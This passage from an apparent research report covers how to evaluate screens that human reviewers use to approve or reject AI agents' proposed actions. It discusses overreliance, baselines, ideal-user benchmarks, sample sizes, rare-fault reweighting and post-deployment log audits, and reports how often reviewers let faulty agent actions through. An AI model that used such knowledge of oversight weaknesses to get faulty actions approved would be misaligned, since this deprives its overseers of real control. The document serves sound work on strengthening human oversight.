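Reviewers also need to know what counts as a good decision. Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people decide whether to book flights, with help from an AI that predicts delays. Participants learn that the AI is right 80% of the time but not how often flights are late. Those who see explanations follow wrong advice more often, and the experimenters conclude that explanations cause overreliance. Hullman and colleagues object that participants could not have worked out the best choice from what they knew, so the experiment can't show that they relied on the AI too much. It would still show that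 explanations changed what they did. To show that people used information badly, researchers have to tell them the base rate and the penalty for each error, then score them by those same penalties. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 39 studies and found that only 7 scored people by the rule that determined their pay, and 14 paid everyone a flat amount.

Researchers should report approval rates, decision times and a measure of calibration. In Hossain and colleagues' study, for example, participants' Brier score was slightly better with the stated consequence than with the log (0.143 against 0.164). Researchers should also name their main comparison in advance, because a study with four screens and half a dozen measures allows many comparisons, any of which could show a difference by chance.

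Splitting the results by whether the AI was right can show whether a presentation just makes people agree with the AI, but such splits are easy to misread. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one kind of assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on 46 questions the AI got right (statistically significant) and by 5.3 points on 76 it got wrong (not significant). This doesn't establish that the assistance worked better on the first group, because that requires testing the difference between the two gains.

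### What the screen has to beat

A new screen can make reviewers more accurate than the old one did and still be a poor use of their time. Reviewers using it should also be more accurate than reviewers working without the AI's help, the AI working without a reviewer, and a reviewer who always defers to the AI.

Always deferring to the AI is the same as "AI alone" if the AI gives a complete answer, but advice sometimes leaves part of the decision open. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) estimated the results of always following the AI by taking decisions clinicians had made without it and sampling those that agreed with its advice. When an agent asks for permission, always deferring means approving every request, and "AI alone" means letting a second program decide what to block.

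Comparisons with people alone make AI assistance look better than comparisons that also include the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). When an AI is more accurate than people, almost anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even a persuasive screen that hides its mistakes.

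Hossain and colleagues evaluated their monitoring software separately, which provides an automated baseline for their results with people. Blocking every alert and every "unknown" would have let through 7 of 120 faulty actions (5.8%) and 113 of 120 sound ones (94.2%). People using the best screen did worse on both counts, approving 24.2% of faulty actions and 85.8% of sound ones. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of cases differed and the software had a complete record of events. With an incomplete record, blocking unknowns cut the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed to 76.7%. Still, an organisation with good records would need to check whether its reviewers improve on automatic blocking.

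*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of a Wisconsin judge alone, the judge with a simple risk formula, and the formula alone. The judge saw the formula's recommendation, based on age and criminal history, in a random subset of bail hearings. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with the formula from about 70% to 75% but did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The formula alone tended to do worse than the judge. A study that measured only agreement would have found an effect without showing whether decisions improved.

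### An ideal user of the same information

None of these baselines shows how well reviewers could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal user who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. The ideal user knows how often the person and the AI are each right in cases of that kind, and always chooses the answer more likely to be right.

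Suppose a reviewer and an AI each judge 100 proposals. They agree on 70 and are right about 60 of those. They disagree on the other 30.

| Subject of the disagreement | Cases | AI right | Reviewer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculation | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Local facts | 12 | 3 | 9 |

The reviewer alone gets 70 right, and the AI alone gets 80. An ideal user would follow the AI on calculations and the reviewer on local facts, and get 86 right. No screen with this information can beat 86 on average, so a screen can improve on the AI alone by at most 6.

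A real reviewer might follow the AI in 18 of the 30 disagreements, just as often as the ideal user, but choose those 18 at random. The expected score is 76, worse than the AI alone. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss, a failure to tell when the AI's answer is better than one's own. Another reviewer might follow the AI on all 18 calculations and also on 6 of the questions about local facts, for an expected score of 83. This reviewer follows the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. A note that the AI has no local data might help the first reviewer, but a general warning probably would not.

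Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much more accurate than they were. Even an ideal user would have gained little by combining their judgment with the AI's, so no presentation could have made the team much more accurate than the AI alone. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school admission questions, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They still fell well short of the ideal user, mostly because they followed the AI on the wrong questions.

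The size of that shortfall is uncertain because every question had a different text, so the researchers could not observe how often the AI was right in identical cases. They calculated their main figures as if the ideal user knew the results in the data beforehand, which overstates how well that user could do. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases.

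The benchmark can also help designers choose what to show. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much an ideal user could gain by adding a piece of information to what people's decisions already reflect. A value near zero means the information is useless or people already use it. In the paper's experiment, a standard explanation reduced errors more when paired with one that highlighted unused information.

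### How many reviewers a test needs

Hossain and colleagues found false approval rates of 32.5% with the log and 24.2% with the stated consequence. Suppose these are the true rates and a new experiment should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, sets out formulas for comparing two proportions. A common simplified version is:

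n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With p₁ = 0.325 and p₂ = 0.242, n is about 460 decisions on faulty proposals for each screen.

This assumes that all decisions are independent, but one reviewer's decisions tend to be alike because some people approve more readily than others. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variation in decisions that comes from differences between reviewers. At 0, two decisions by one person are no more alike than decisions by two people. At 1, everyone treats all faulty proposals the same way, so a second decision adds nothing. Stevenson allows for this by multiplying the sample by the design effect, where m is the number of decisions per person:

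design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each reviewer judges six faulty proposals and the correlation between decisions by the same reviewer is 0.1, the design effect is 1.5. The experiment then needs about 690 decisions for each screen, or 115 reviewers per screen.

| Intraclass correlation | Decisions on faulty proposals, per screen | Reviewers per screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 460 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 690 | 115 |
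| 0.2 | 920 | 154 |
| 0.4 | 1,380 | 230 |

Most intraclass correlations are between 0 and 0.2, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, though the sepsis researchers planned for values up to 0.4. Estimating the correlation in a pilot is safer.

Hossain and colleagues had 20 reviewers per screen. With a correlation of 0.1, that gives only about 20% power to detect a true difference of 8 points. The observed difference would have had to reach roughly 14 points to be significant, so a significant result would have exaggerated the true difference.

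Giving each reviewer more cases reduces the number of reviewers needed, but only up to a point. The experiment would need 64 reviewers per screen if each judged 24 faulty proposals, and at least 46 however many cases each judged. In *How Many Participants?*, Miller (2023) simulated reaction-time experiments and found that, for most effects, many participants with few trials gave more power than few participants with many trials.

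The formula doesn't correct for using too few different proposals. If 115 people all judge the same six faults, the result may apply only to those six. Researchers should draw each person's cases from a large pool and account for differences between cases in the analysis, as Hossain and colleagues did.

Showing that a screen doesn't lower approval of sound proposals takes even more people. If reviewers approve 87% of sound proposals with either screen, ruling out a loss of more than five percentage points with 80% power would require about 710 independent decisions. That is equivalent to 178 reviewers judging six sound proposals each, again assuming a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same reviewer.

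### Adjusting for rare faults and unequal costs

Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were faulty, but at work the share may be 2%. If the approval rates stay the same, the results are easy to reweight:

cost per proposal = base rate × false approval rate × k + (1 − base rate) × (1 − correct approval rate)

The unit of cost is one needless refusal, and k is how many times worse a false approval is.

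| | Restriction and log | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when half are faulty | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy when 2% are faulty | 87.1% | 85.6% |
| Cost per 1,000 when 2% are faulty and k = 5 | 155 | 163 |
| Cost per 1,000 when 2% are faulty and k = 50 | 448 | 381 |

Reviewers are more accurate with the stated consequence in the laboratory, but they are more accurate with the log when only 2% of proposals are faulty. Even then, the stated consequence leads to less total harm if a false approval is more than about 10 times as bad as a needless refusal. This threshold is very uncertain because there are 49 sound proposals for every faulty one, so a tiny error in the measured rate of correct approvals has a large effect on the total.

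The low-prevalence effect will probably change the approval rates too. In Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools, the criterion rose by 0.78 as the share of pictures with a tool fell from 50% to 2%. If it rose as much here and d′ did not change, reviewers would approve about 63% of faulty requests with the log and 53% with the stated consequence. They would approve about 97% of sound requests with either. The threshold would fall from 10 to about 3. Searching for tools is a different task, so this is only a check on how much the assumption matters.

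A direct test at a realistic base rate would be better but would require many more decisions. Getting 690 decisions on faulty proposals would take 34,500 decisions per screen if 2% of proposals were faulty, compared with 6,900 if 10% were. An organisation could run the main experiment with a high proportion of faulty proposals and a smaller one at 10% to see how far reviewers' criteria shift.

### Other differences between the laboratory and work

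The best participants are the people who will use the screen, because volunteers may respond to it differently from officials. Officials know the rules and local circumstances, but they also have habits and other work waiting. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants did. That comparison is exploratory, because the studies with crowdworkers probably differed in other ways too.

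Short sessions can't show what happens after months of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with the effects of repeated exposure. They propose giving some people the assistance throughout and others none, while the rest start or stop at staggered times. The same design works for a new screen. Suppose that on day 60 the groups catch these shares of faults:

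| Group | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Never had the new screen | 40% |
| Using it for the first time today | 55% |
| Had it since day 1 | 45% |
| Had it until yesterday | 33% |

The screen immediately raises accuracy by 15 points, but reviewers lose 10 of those points as they get used to it. A single-session experiment would show only the initial gain. The last group does 7 points worse than people who never had the screen, which suggests that its members have lost some skill at checking without it.

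People who know they are being tested may not behave as they do at work. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume participants bring their everyday goals into an experiment. Paying participants for correct decisions gives them a clear goal, but it may not be the one they have at work. A trial comes closer to capturing their usual behaviour if it runs during normal work and reviewers know that the organisation tests screens but not when.

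Test cases from old AI models are another problem, because newer models may make different mistakes. A reviewer who catches an invented law in a summary from 2023 may miss a subtly wrong exemption in one from 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues' new analysis resembles their earlier one, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covered mostly older kinds of AI. This gives some reason to think that broad patterns persist, but an average over many tasks is little guide to particular faults. Test cases should include real mistakes by the model the organisation uses now, with new cases added when the model changes.

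### Measuring after adoption

Once a screen is in use, the organisation no longer knows which proposals are faulty, but it can learn something from its logs. The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) would count a person as really approving an agent's actions only if the records show that reviewers take time over them and sometimes edit or reject them. If the records show automatic acceptance, it would classify the agent as one that mostly works without approval, regardless of its settings. It also suggests planting harmless mistakes and blocking them before they take effect.

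Logs can't show whether decisions are right. If rejections fall from 5% to 2%, the AI may have improved or reviewers may have stopped reading. Evaluators should compare approval times within one type of request, because a quick approval of a spelling correction is no cause for concern. Employees who know their manager watches these times can also leave a request open for a minute before clicking.

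Blinded second reviews provide better evidence. Another person judges a random sample of past proposals without seeing the first decision, and someone with more time or expertise settles disagreements. The sample should include rejected proposals, since the review would otherwise miss needless refusals.

Even a fairly large sample of approved proposals will contain few false approvals. If 2% of proposals are faulty and reviewers approve 24.2% of those and 85.8% of sound ones, only about 0.6% of approved proposals are faulty. A second review of 200 approved proposals would find about one. If the second reviewer also wrongly objected to 5% of sound proposals, they would raise about ten false objections for each real fault. An organisation can take more of its sample from risky types of request, as long as it weights the results to match their true share.

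Outcomes are another source of evidence, but reviewers' decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. If a reviewer rejects a proposal, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and show that random assignment partly solves it. For example, an organisation could randomly send 10,000 proposals to reviewers with the old screen and 10,000 to reviewers with the new one.

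| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 9,000 | 8,800 |
| Approved and later found faulty | 120 | 80 |
| Rejected | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Both groups started with about the same number of faulty proposals, so reviewers with the new screen must have caught about 40 more, and the other 160 of their 200 extra rejections were sound proposals. The organisation can work this out without knowing whether any particular rejection was right, but only if faults in approved proposals are eventually discovered. Discovery is likely for a payment to the wrong account and much less likely for a summary that left out a legal objection.
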